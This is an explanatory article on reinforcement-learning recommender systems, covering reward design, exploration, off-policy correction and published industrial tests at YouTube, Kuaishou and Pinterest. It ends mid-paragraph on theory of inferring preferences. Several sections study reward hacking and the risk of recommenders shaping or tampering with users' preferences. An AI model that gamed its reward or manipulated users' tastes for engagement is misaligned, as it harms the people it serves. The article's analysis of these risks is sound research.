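# Recommender systems that learn user preferences through reinforcement learning, and objectives not fully known in advance

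## What it means for a recommender's objective to be learned in use

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular user, such as the next video on YouTube, the products on an Amazon page, or the songs in a Spotify queue. It is needed because a catalogue may contain millions of items and a phone screen has room for only a few. On most large services, it chooses based on what the user did before. Some of these systems keep learning from each user after release, so an engineer who has read all of a system's code may still be unable to predict what it will promote to a given person a month later.

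Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to build such a system. RL trains a system by trial and feedback to choose actions that increase its total reward over time. The reward is a number, which a recommender usually computes with a formula from measures of engagement such as clicks, likes, viewing time and return visits.

The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, officially described the idea in a memorandum on its definition of an AI system. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that a developer may write an objective directly into a system or leave it implicit in rules or training data. The memorandum adds a category for objectives "not fully known in advance". Its example is a recommender that learns from feedback to "gradually narrow down a model of individual users' preferences". The OECD calls this "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but engineers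 mostly use that term for training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, whereas recommenders learn chiefly from what people click and watch. A bigger difficulty is that "objective" can mean the formula the system optimises, the user's own wishes, or whatever the system ends up promoting.

### The loop, and how reinforcement learning describes it

The system holds a record of the user's history. A rule called the policy, usually a trained network, uses this record to choose the next item to recommend. The user watches, skips, likes or leaves, and the system adds that response to the record before the policy chooses again. Large services split the policy into stages. A fast retrieval model narrows the catalogue to plausible candidates, and a slower ranking model puts them in order.

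Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, translate this loop into the standard mathematics of RL, the Markov decision process. It has five parts, and a music feed from Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, fills in each of them:

- The state $s_t$ is what the system has on record at step $t$, here the user's listening history.
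- The action $a_t$ is the recommendation, here one track.
- The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ scores the response, here one point for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the user played.
- The transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the chance of each possible next state after an action. In the music feed the next state is the old history with the new track and the user's response added to it.
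- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Matveev and colleagues use 0.9.

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step. The sum of discounted rewards is then

$$G = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest average $G$, taken over everything left to chance, such as whether the user clicks. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the system learns to count rewards. At $\gamma=0.9$, the immediate response has full weight, the next has a weight of 0.9, and a response ten steps later has a weight of about 0.35. At $\gamma=0$, only the immediate response counts, and the system is myopic.

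How far ahead a recommender looks can change which clip it chooses. Suppose one clip guarantees a click now, after which the user leaves, and another gives a 50% chance of a click now and at each of the next two steps. A myopic system counts only the immediate click, so it prefers the first clip, which is worth 1 rather than 0.5. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the second clip is worth $0.5\times(1+0.9+0.81)$, or about 1.36, so the system prefers that one.

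Many recommenders use a simpler learner called a bandit, which also learns from rewards but treats each choice as a single step. Afsar and colleagues distinguish bandits from full RL by noting that actions in a bandit problem cannot affect the state. This is a mathematical assumption, and a real user may still change under a bandit's recommendations, but the training objective gives the bandit no credit for the change.

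### Reward formula, user model and effective objective

The designers write the reward formula, assigning so many points for a like and so many for a minute of viewing. They usually settle it before release and revise it occasionally. Afsar and colleagues describe this work as mostly trial and error, with no definite rule to follow. Parts of the formula may come from data. *GenRec* (2026), a paper on a ranking model at Netflix, describes rewards based on estimates, from past records, of how closely a short-term event is associated with long-term outcomes. Such a formula still exists before any particular user arrives.

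The user model, which comes later, is the system's constantly updated estimate of how one user will respond to items. For a new user, it contains little more than averages across other users.

The effective objective is what the trained system's choices in fact promote for a given user. Nobody writes it down, and it results from the formula and the user model together. "One point per click" amounts to promoting football for a person whose user model predicts clicks on football, and baking for a person whose user model predicts clicks on baking. The term describes a pattern in the choices and does not imply that the software contains a goal. The pattern can differ from what the designers hoped for. *GenRec* gives examples for Netflix, such as a model that over-recommends binge-watching or favors immediate clicks over long-term retention.

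The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, make a similar distinction between explicit and implicit objectives. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, for instance as a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives can be deduced from a system's behaviour and may arise from its interaction with its environment. The guidelines distinguish both from the system's intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider offers it.

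The designers know the formula, the horizon and the learning algorithm in advance, and the OECD holds that the setting of objectives can always be traced back to a human being. The designers do not know which items the formula will favour for a person who has not yet responded to them. This is the ordinary uncertainty anyone has about a stranger, and the system reduces it by observing the person's responses.

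The objective is also open in a stronger sense. Even designers who knew a user's tastes perfectly could only assign probabilities to what the system will come to promote, because what it learns depends on the user's responses to the items it happens to show and on the order in which it shows them.

### What changes after release

Many recommenders adapt to their users without any RL. In the simplest form of adaptation, only the user's history changes. When a user watches three cooking videos and gets a fourth, the policy has received a different input, but the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same. Retraining goes further by fitting new weights to fresh logs from all users, so the same history may then lead to a different recommendation. The Commission's guidelines define adaptiveness similarly, as self-learning after which the same inputs may produce different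 results. Read strictly, this definition covers retraining but not a fixed network given a longer history.

Reinforcement learning is defined by what the training maximizes, which is the discounted sum of rewards over a sequence of recommendations. It doesn't have to happen while the system is in use. Matveev and colleagues train their policy entirely on logs collected by an earlier policy (off-policy learning), and a company could release such a policy and never update its weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) accordingly distinguishes online learning during a deployment from offline analysis between deployments.

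Zou and Sun (2025) reviewed 228 industrial papers from 2020 to 2024 in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*. All of the papers reported a live A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. The methods that industry widely adopted rely primarily on supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a recorded outcome such as a click. Systems can also adapt quickly without full RL. One news system in the survey refreshes its models every hour, and a video service runs a bandit that updates in real time. For shopping and other transaction services, however, Zou and Sun call RL the mainstream approach to balancing short-term and long-term goals.

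Papers from 2026 fit this picture but don't settle the proportions. Matveev and colleagues say that developers typically train the common type of retrieval model on myopic supervised objectives. In *GenRec*, a Netflix team weights supervised training by reward. RL brought additional gains in the team's trials, but they left it for future work because of the training cost. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest present a framework for improving retention, which they offer as an alternative to costly RL. Pinterest uses it in its home feed, search and notifications.

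A recommender can also use RL without optimising for the long term. According to Matveev and colleagues, the deployed systems OneRec and OxygenREC use RL to bring their recommendations into line with a separate ranking model, and do not optimise long-term reward. Since companies can pursue long-term engagement without RL too, one has to look at a service's training objective to know whether it does so.

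### Two topics and one unlucky item

Very small learners already show how chance enters. Take a bandit that offers two topics, A and B, and earns one point per click. Its whole user model consists of two estimated click rates. Both start at 0.5, and the learner counts this starting value as two past observations, one of them a click. The user then clicks three of four items on A and ignores the only item on B. The new estimates are

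$$\hat p_A=\frac{1+3}{2+4}=\frac{4}{6}\approx 0.67,\qquad \hat p_B=\frac{1+0}{2+1}=\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.33$$

A greedy learner, one that always shows the topic with the best estimate, now drops B. Suppose the true rates are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. Then B was the better topic, and the user ignored that one item by bad luck, which happens one time in five. The learner cannot discover this, because it collects evidence only on what it shows. It will return to B only if the estimate for A falls below one third. The quickest way for that to happen is for the user to ignore seven A items in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 600. As the estimate for A settles near 0.6, the error becomes harder to undo. By showing A instead of B, the learner loses about 20 clicks in every 100 recommendations, and clicks are its own measure of success.

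*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes the general form of this trap as a closed feedback loop, in which the recommender and the user reinforce each other's choices. The remedy is exploration, which means showing items the system is unsure about to learn how the user responds. *Evolution of the user's content* (2013) explains that exploration is needed since the items that look best may only look that way because the learner's knowledge is imprecise. The learner therefore has to show some items that look worse, which somewhat lowers the user's satisfaction in the short run.

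The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a topic at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the topic with the highest estimate. With ε at 0.1 and two topics, B appears in about 5 of every 100 recommendations. If B's true rate is 0.8, five more B items bring about four clicks, and the estimate for B rises to $(1+4)/(3+5)$, or 0.625. By then the estimate for A is close to 0.6, so with average luck the learner switches to B after roughly a hundred recommendations. If B's true rate were 0.2 instead, the random picks would lose about two clicks per hundred recommendations.

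Thompson sampling, another common method, explores more when the learner is more uncertain. Before each choice, the learner randomly draws a click rate for each topic from the values that are plausible given the data, then shows the topic with the higher draw. With the counts above, and with all rates equally plausible at the outset, B has the higher draw one time in seven. That share falls with each further miss on B and rises with each click. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) compared both methods with greedy selection in simulations that began with about one rating per user, which is close to the amount of data the learner has on B.

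The repair is slower in a real catalogue, which has many more topics. With a thousand topics and ε at 0.1, a random pick lands on any given topic once in 10,000 recommendations on average. *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (2020) found in experiments that random picks do shrink a user's "blind spot", the items the system keeps out of view, but concluded that this naive exploration is not enough over repeated rounds. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) disputes the usual assumption that more exploration is desirable as long as performance does not drop sharply, and studies the point at which more novelty stops being useful to the user.

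A second user has the same tastes, 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and the same greedy learner. This user also clicks three of four items on A, but happens to click the one item on B, so both estimates stand at two thirds. As more evidence comes in, the estimate for A drifts down towards 0.6 and the learner shows B again. Despite identical tastes and software, the first user gets a feed of A and the second will probably get a feed of B, because they responded differently to a single item.

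Retraining on the first user's log will not correct the mistake, because the log contains steady clicks on A and almost nothing about B. Off-policy methods try to correct for which items an earlier policy showed. They multiply each logged result by the new policy's probability of showing that item, divided by the old policy's probability of showing it. This works only for items that the old policy showed at least sometimes. If it had stopped showing B altogether, the log contains no results for B to reweight.

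### Discovering a preference and shaping one

In the example, the system's estimates of the click rates change while the true rates stay fixed. When exploration leads the system to recommend B again, it learns that the user already liked B. This is preference discovery, and the user may be the one who makes the discovery. In preference shaping, recommendations change what the user wants, whether or not anyone intended it. The OECD's phrase about narrowing down a model of the user's preferences fits discovery well because it implies that those preferences stay fixed while the system learns them.

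Suppose instead that seeing fifty items on A raises this user's true click rate for A from 0.6 to 0.9. The estimate rises too. But it would rise in the same way if the user had not changed and the system had become better at picking among items on A, so a click log is not enough to tell which happened.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the example of two students to show that users with the same recorded behaviour can have different interests. Alice and Bob have each received the same three articles on student politics and clicked all three, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system's state, which might consist of click counts by category over the last hour or day, is the same for both, but they are likely to respond differently to an article on federal politics. Kasirzadeh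 and Evans therefore add a hidden variable to the model for the interests that behaviour has not revealed, and draw a causal link to it from earlier recommendations. The link represents the possibility that recommendations change later interests, but they do not propose a precise model of how this happens.

A recommender shapes a person's preferences if they end up different from what they would have been otherwise. Tastes also change with age, friends and the news, so change over time is weak evidence of shaping by itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a baseline called natural preference shifts, meaning how a user's preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. This only roughly approximates having no recommender, since random items also influence the user. Some cases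 remain unclear under any baseline. If a listener comes to love opera after twenty recommended arias, people can disagree about whether she already had the taste before the first. An experiment on many listeners could at least address whether she would have come to love opera without the recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues assume that any recommender policy will influence preferences to some extent, and they say that even myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

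### Three questions for the evidence

Claims that recommenders change people run together three questions, which the two-topic learner helps to keep apart.

Whether the system gains from changing its user depends on how heavily it discounts future clicks. Suppose again that showing fifty items on A raises its click rate to 0.9, above B's 0.8, but only after the fiftieth. Recommending A instead of B then loses 0.2 clicks per item for fifty items and gains 0.1 per item ever after. For a user who never leaves, the gain outweighs the loss only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.992; at 0.9, the loss is far larger. Theorists say a training objective has an influence incentive when it rewards changing the user, and one can establish this on paper, given assumptions about how users respond.

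A possible gain affects a policy only once training finds it. The data must contain runs of A long enough to show the gain, and the learner must be able to connect the later clicks with the earlier recommendations. A bandit that treats every choice as a single step gives the early items no credit for the later clicks.

Determining whether users actually change requires evidence about the users themselves, not just the reward formula or the trained policy. Users could change even if the system gains no reward from it. The greedy learner above may show someone topic A for years because they ignored one item on B, and this could change the person's tastes even though the reward formula gives no incentive to change them.

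## What companies report about the systems they run

Whether changing its users would increase a recommender's reward depends on how that reward is defined and over what time horizon the system maximizes it. Papers by company engineers about systems in use provide the fullest public record of both. A typical paper describes the reward, the learning method and the result of a live A/B test.

### Learning from an older policy's logs

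*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that selects from millions of videos and learns from logged clicks and viewing time. It uses REINFORCE, an RL method that raises the probability of each logged recommendation in proportion to the reward that followed. A video that was recommended often therefore gets many small increases, even if each reward was low. The logs contain responses only to videos that earlier versions of the recommender showed, so the new policy tends to make similar recommendations.

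*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small simulation from the YouTube paper that illustrates the problem with numbers. There are ten items, and item $i$ always earns a reward of $i$, so item 10 is the best. The old policy favours the worst items, showing item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, which is 10/55 for item 1 and 1/55 for item 10. In 55 typical recommendations, item 1 appears ten times and item 10 appears once, so each earns 10 points in total. A learner that does not correct for how often each item was shown gives the best and worst items the same probability, about 4.5%, and favours the items in the middle. Its average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 for the old policy and 10 for always showing item 10.

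Importance weighting, the off-policy correction from the two-topic example, repairs this by giving each logged result the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the new policy's probability of showing item $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the old policy's. Suppose the new policy starts out showing all ten items equally often. Item 10 then has a weight of $(1/10)/(1/55)=5.5$, and item 1 has a weight of 0.55. The totals of 10 and 10 become 55 and 5.5, the same ten-to-one ratio as the true rewards, and training now moves towards item 10. For a run of several recommendations the weights multiply, as they do in the music feed of Matveev and colleagues, and that brings difficulties of its own.

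YouTube shows several videos at once, so its recommender needs a further correction, called "top-K", for pages of K items. In a second simulation, one item has a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. Ordinary importance weighting puts nearly all the probability on the best item, although a page with two places should also show the runner-up. The top-K correction gives the runner-up a probability of roughly 40%. YouTube's engineers introduced these changes one at a time and tested each against the previous version, so, according to the survey, nobody can add the gains together.

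### Longer horizons at YouTube, and notifications at Facebook

A year later YouTube tested a recommender that accounts for effects further in the future. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduces SlateQ, a method for choosing a slate, which is the set of videos on one page. Even 20 candidates and three places give 1,140 possible slates, and a real catalogue has far too many to learn a separate value for each. SlateQ learns one long-term value per video and assumes that the user picks at most one video from the page. A slate's value is then the sum of its videos' values, each multiplied by the chance that the user picks it.

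When a user clicks a video, the training target for that video is the engagement it produced plus the discounted value of the next home page the user visits. Suppose someone watches a video for 6 minutes. The next home page has two videos, with a 60% and a 40% chance of a click and long-term values of 10 and 5 minutes, so it is worth 8 minutes. The discount depends on the time between visits:

$$\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$$

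Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times of the visits and $c$ sets the time scale. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $c$ is one day, a return after three days is weighted by 0.73, and the target is $6+0.73\times 8$, or about 11.8 minutes. If the person returns the next day instead, the target is 13.2 minutes. A video therefore gets more credit if people come back soon after watching it.

The live test lasted three weeks. The control was YouTube's production model, which the engineers had already tuned heavily for immediate engagement. Both networks had the same structure and inputs, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of the horizon. Users in the long-horizon group spent more time engaged per session throughout the test, so there was evidently longer-term reward for a policy to find. The test doesn't show whether the extra time came from videos that suited people better or videos that made them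 want more.

*Horizon* (2018) describes a shared RL platform built by Facebook engineers. Facebook used it mainly to make notifications more relevant. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the reward accounted for people's interactions and activity on Facebook and the volume of notifications sent. Another Facebook team used the platform to reduce the data used by 360-degree videos without harming the viewing experience.

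### OneRec-V2 and the move to live feedback

The most detailed recent account comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose services have about 400 million daily users. Its recommender, OneRec, gives each video a three-part code and generates the next video's code one part at a time, much as a language model generates words. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the second version learns.

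In the first version, RL depended on a reward model, a separately trained network that combines several aims into one score. OneRec generated trial recommendations, and the reward model scored them without any user seeing them. Kuaishou's engineers give two reasons for changing this. Generating and scoring the extra recommendations took so much computing power that they could do it for only 1% of users. They also feared reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model, raising its score without improving anything for users. For example, if the reward model overrated videos with a puppy in the first frame, the policy would learn to recommend more of them, and users' reactions could not correct the error because users never saw the trial recommendations. The technical report presents reward hacking as a risk and documents no case of it.

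OneRec-V2 computes its reward from what users did with videos the app actually showed them. The technical report says this avoids reward hacking. Using this feedback does remove the reward model's errors, but the new reward is mostly viewing time, a proxy that can be a poor sign of satisfaction. A policy can still raise viewing time in ways that don't benefit users.

Raw viewing time also favours long videos, so the engineers corrected for length. They group each user's past videos by length, using wider ranges for longer videos. A new video's score $q$ is the share of past videos in its group that the user watched for no longer than this one. Suppose a user watches 20 seconds of a 30-second clip and 60 seconds of a ten-minute film. If she watched nine out of ten earlier short clips for 20 seconds or less, the clip scores 0.9. If she watched only three out of ten earlier long films for a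 minute or less, the film scores 0.3, even though she watched it for longer than the clip.

The system then turns the scores into rewards:

- A video in the top quarter of its training batch gets +1, unless the user disliked it.
- A video that the user marked with a negative response such as "dislike" gets −1.
- Every other video gets 0 and drops out of the training.

A dislike overrides any amount of viewing. Skipping a video after one second does not count against it, because giving no feedback is treated as neither approval nor disapproval. The score is relative to the user's own habits, so someone who rarely finishes videos can still produce positive examples.

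OneRec is among the largest RL recommenders in service. Each of its rewards concerns one video, and the reward formula gives a recommendation no credit for what the user does the following week. The engineers expect this formula to serve long-term use, and they list optimising long-term value directly as future work.

OneRec also uses importance weighting, which requires the probability with which each video was chosen. That probability is known for videos that OneRec recommended, but it cannot be recovered for videos from Kuaishou's older, multi-stage recommender. The engineers set the importance ratio to 1 for those videos, so training does not correct for how the older recommender selected them.

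### What the feedback loop did

The technical report describes OneRec's large deployment as an opportunity for self-improvement in a "continuous feedback loop", and one experiment tests that idea. By then OneRec served a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic. The engineers used the new reward to train two versions on about the same number of examples. One learned only from the older recommender's choices, and the other also learned from OneRec's choices, including those of the version under test.

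Training on responses to the older recommender's choices raised the time people spent in the main app by 0.165% compared with OneRec-V1, but cut the number of videos viewed by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When the training included responses to OneRec's own recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.227%, videos viewed by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Including them improved the results on every measure except time spent watching videos, which rose by 0.65% instead of 1.05%.

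Another experiment kept the new network fixed and varied the reward. The figures below are for the main app, again as changes from OneRec-V1:

| Measure | Reward model | Live feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

Live feedback led to slightly more time in the app, which Kuaishou considers the most important measure. The reward model led to far more comments, because its score combines several aims while the live reward is almost entirely viewing time. Randomly chosen users of the same app commented either 15% more or hardly more at all, depending on the reward formula. The experiment did not measure reward hacking, so its results don't show whether the problem existed or went away.

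In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and by 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. For a person who spends an hour a day there, that is about 17 and 27 seconds. Retention over seven days rose by 0.069% and 0.034%. The test compared all of V2, including its new network design, with V1, so these figures do not isolate the effect of live feedback.

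OneRec-V2 handled only part of the requests in that test, but it handled every request in a separate group that made up 1% of traffic. In that group, likes, follows, comments and shares rose by between 12.8% and 31%, depending on the measure and the app. Views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. Cluster density rose by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively, which suggests that recommendations bunched more closely around similar material. Kuaishou's engineers call these trends concerning. The drop in views of new videos also matters for the two-topic learner's problem, because a system learns little about videos it seldom shows.

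### Kuaishou's later systems

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), a later variant, adds separate generators for watch time, sharing and new (cold-start) videos, and guarantees each a quota of candidates. In a seven-day test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, usage time rose by 0.37%, the number of users still active a week later by 0.19% and the cold-start measure by 2.09%, compared with a single-generator OneRec. At least in that market, showing more new videos did not reduce engagement.

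*RECAP* (2026) represents a user's interests as a structured, readable profile rather than the long lists of numbers that many recommenders use. It uses RL on past user feedback to train a language model to update the profile. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou's overseas service, it raised usage time by 0.139%. An engineer could read such a profile to see what the system has inferred about a person, though other parts of the recommender still select videos based on it.

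Kuaishou's shopping search has also moved away from reward models. In *OneSearch-V2*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a separate reward model with direct feedback from shoppers. They cite reward hacking, which they trace to using sales conversion as the only measure, and they added a reward for how well a product matches the search. Orders rose by 2.11%. Product relevance, as judged by people rather than inferred from clicks or purchases, rose by 1.65%.

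*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services section, in which a newer model worked alongside OneRec. It reports gains in revenue and in the number of items shown.

### Scoring two videos by hand

Kuaishou's push notifications, which appear on a phone and invite the user back into the app, have a reward simple enough to work out on paper. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, explain that a click reflects only initial interest, and that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait. Their system therefore looks at the videos that a user watches in the session after clicking a notification, and scores each one by a fixed table:

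| User's response | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid play, visit to the author's profile, time spent in the comments | +2 |
| Like, follow, share, written comment | +1 |
| Short play | −2 |
| Dislike | −5 |
| Report | −10 |

Points from different responses add up. Suppose a user watches a recipe video long enough for a valid play and likes it. The recipe video scores $2+1=3$. She then watches a video of two strangers arguing, spends time in the comments, writes an angry reply and shares the video with a friend. If each response counts separately, the argument video scores $2+2+1+1=6$.

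Before training, the system subtracts the session's average score from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the session contains only these two videos, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the quarrel gets +1 and the recipe −1. Training then makes the system less likely to recommend the recipe, even though the user watched and liked it. If she had also opened a third video and left at once, the scores would be 3, 6 and −2, and the recipe would get about +0.2, the quarrel +1.1 and the abandoned video −1.3.

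The table contains value judgements that another designer could have made differently. Time in the comments is worth two likes, and an angry comment scores the same as a grateful one. A dislike cancels five likes, but if the user had disliked the quarrel after all that activity, its raw score would still be 1. Only a report to the moderators would push it below zero, to −4. Because scoring stops when the session ends, a user who regrets the evening the next morning cannot lower the score.

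When Liang and colleagues added this reward to a version trained on clicks alone, complete plays rose by 0.90%, likes by 0.75% and shares by 7.57%. They interpreted the gains as a sign of greater satisfaction, but likes and shares earn points in the reward and complete plays are a measure of playing time, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked. The click-trained version raised the number of daily users by 0.126% compared with Kuaishou's previous notification system. Adding the reward increased this gain to 0.153%, and adding a component that recommends authors increased it to 0.181%.

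### Pinterest's rewards for later behaviour

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has tried to reward recommendations for their longer-term effects. Return visits over several weeks are too rare and too hard to trace to one Pin, so Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4% of these people were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks, which was the outcome the team wanted to predict.

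Saving Pins and exploring chains of related Pins were associated with this change. Light contact with many topics looked like a good sign until the engineers accounted for how many Pins each person had seen, and then it became a bad one. The predictions were moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From further data, the engineers infer that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to a quicker return. They note that this evidence is observational. A keen user may save more and come back sooner without the saving causing the return.

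The main reward credits a Pin with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the user's action at the $i$-th step after the Pin, and $n$ is the number of steps until the session ends. If each action is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a Pin followed by a save at the first step and a download at the third earns $1+0.81=1.81$. Pinterest trains ordinary supervised models to predict such rewards and adds the predictions to its ranking score. This method uses no RL, but its horizon is a whole session, longer than the single video that OneRec-V2's reward covers. On the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions", those with at least one meaningful action, by 0.36%. A version that rewarded later saves raised them by 0.16%.

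A second reward penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. When first launched, it penalised any visit under one second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return, and that the home feed was drawing activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The engineers found that half a second was a better limit for these users. A relaunch with separate limits raised successful sessions by 0.16% and total time spent by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

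The third reward is the most relevant to changing preferences. It doubles the training weight of a Pin if the user engaged with it and it is far from all of that user's known interests. It does not distinguish between a liking the feed helped the user discover and one the feed created. In the live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%, and saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%. Pinterest says the aim is to help people build connections to new uses over time.

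### What a live test can establish

An A/B test is strong evidence about behaviour. It assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a difference between two large groups comes from the recommender rather than from who is in them. When Kuaishou reports that users spent more time in the app, the new system probably caused the increase.

It is harder to tell from such a test what users want, because more viewing or clicking can come from better picks or from changed tastes. To separate the two, a company could give both groups the same recommender after the test and see whether their choices still differ. It could also ask people what they want before and after the test. The live results for OneRec-V2, HGenPush and Pinterest's rewards include neither comparison. The OneRec-V2 technical report describes a link between viewing time and long-term satisfaction, but its live tests measure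 only usage.

The tests are also short. Kuaishou's ran for seven to ten days in the papers that give a length, YouTube's for three weeks, and Pinterest's for about a month. Tests this short would hardly detect a taste that develops over a year or a slow loss of interest.

Companies decide which results to publish. The industrial papers that Zou and Sun surveyed all reported a live test, but outsiders don't know how many tested versions were never released. Pinterest's account of its first launch is unusual, but it too ends with a success. Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests, because they have no access to the traffic. Kuaishou has made some of its work open in *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), which presents open models and their benchmark scores. Researchers can use these to check how well the models predict recorded choices, but not how people would respond to a different feed.

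### When the system makes the video

All the systems described so far choose from existing items. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Kuaishou uses in part of its advertising to produce new video advertisements that fit a user's predicted interests. A recommender first generates two codes, one for content, such as topics and objects, and one for style, rhythm and atmosphere. A language model turns the codes and the product's details into instructions for each shot. Three software agents then plan the pictures, sound and effects. In the paper's example, a woman aged 25 to 34 with an interest in baby care and good-value shopping gets an advertisement made for that profile.

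Making a video takes far longer than opening an app, so the system makes videos in advance and stores them. The app shows a stored video that matches the user's codes. If there is none, it shows the nearest match and queues the missing video to be made. People with the same predicted interests can therefore see the same advertisement.

The reward puts user feedback first and treats quality and fit as minimum standards:

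$$R=R_{\text{feedback}}-\lambda_a\max(0,\tau_a-R_a)-\lambda_q\max(0,\tau_q-R_q)$$

$R_a$ measures how well the video fits the predicted interests, and $R_q$ measures its quality. Their thresholds are $\tau_a$ and $\tau_q$, and the multipliers $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_q$ set the penalties for falling short. Once a video passes both thresholds, more clicks and purchases still increase the reward, but better quality does not.

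In live tests, a system that generates personalised videos earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than a recommender that generates codes but picks existing videos. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to generating the videos. That step appears to account for only about one percentage point, because the new codes alone raised revenue by 0.90% when used to pick existing videos. The paper reports revenue, but not whether viewers wanted what they bought or came to want different things.

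A system that generates videos has far more possible actions than one with a fixed catalogue, which can influence a user only through videos that somebody chose to make. Training can also adjust the style and pacing of generated videos for their effect on clicks. The feedback reward combines real responses with predictions from Kuaishou's ranking models, because real responses are sparse and slow to arrive. Predictions are least reliable for videos unlike those a model has learned from, and a system that generates videos can produce any number of such videos. The same danger led the OneRec engineers to give up their reward model.

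## Theory: what clicks and viewing time can reveal about preferences

Companies compute almost all of these rewards from users' behaviour, which they treat as a fair guide to what people want. Theorists have asked when that is justified. A system that starts without information about a person's preferences may be unable to infer them from clicks and viewing time, even with unlimited data, because behaviour also depends on what the system showed and how the person makes choices.

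### One log, many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring preferences from behaviour. Researchers look for a reward that would explain the behaviour they observe, whereas in ordinary RL the reward is given and the task is to find behaviour that earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions generally fit the same behaviour. To choose among them, researchers add an assumption about how people decide, usually that people do what is best for them, perhaps with occasional mistakes.

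A common formula for such a person gives the chance that she watches a video as

$$P(\text{watch})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}$$

where $u$ is what the video is worth to her compared with skipping it, and $\beta$ measures how erratic her choices are. With $u=1$ and $\beta=1$, she watches 73% of the time. With $u=2$ and $\beta=2$, she also watches 73% of the time, so a mildly interested careful chooser and a keen careless one produce the same log. More data pins down the ratio $u/\beta$ but never the two numbers separately.

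Ranking one person's videos depends on the direction of her preferences and hardly at all on their strength. The formula also gives 73% when $u$ and $\beta$ are both −1, which describes someone who regularly picks what is worse for her. The log alone can't rule this out. We have to assume that people tend to choose what is better for them, and that assumption fails when someone stays up scrolling and regrets it.

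### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyse what happens when a platform assumes that people's choices show what they want, but people sometimes choose things they don't want. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

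In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item while she is still interested. After each item, she remains interested with probability $q$, the "span" of the content. With every item, she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability $p$, the "moreishness" of the content, the item hooks the impulsive self and the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self can close the app.

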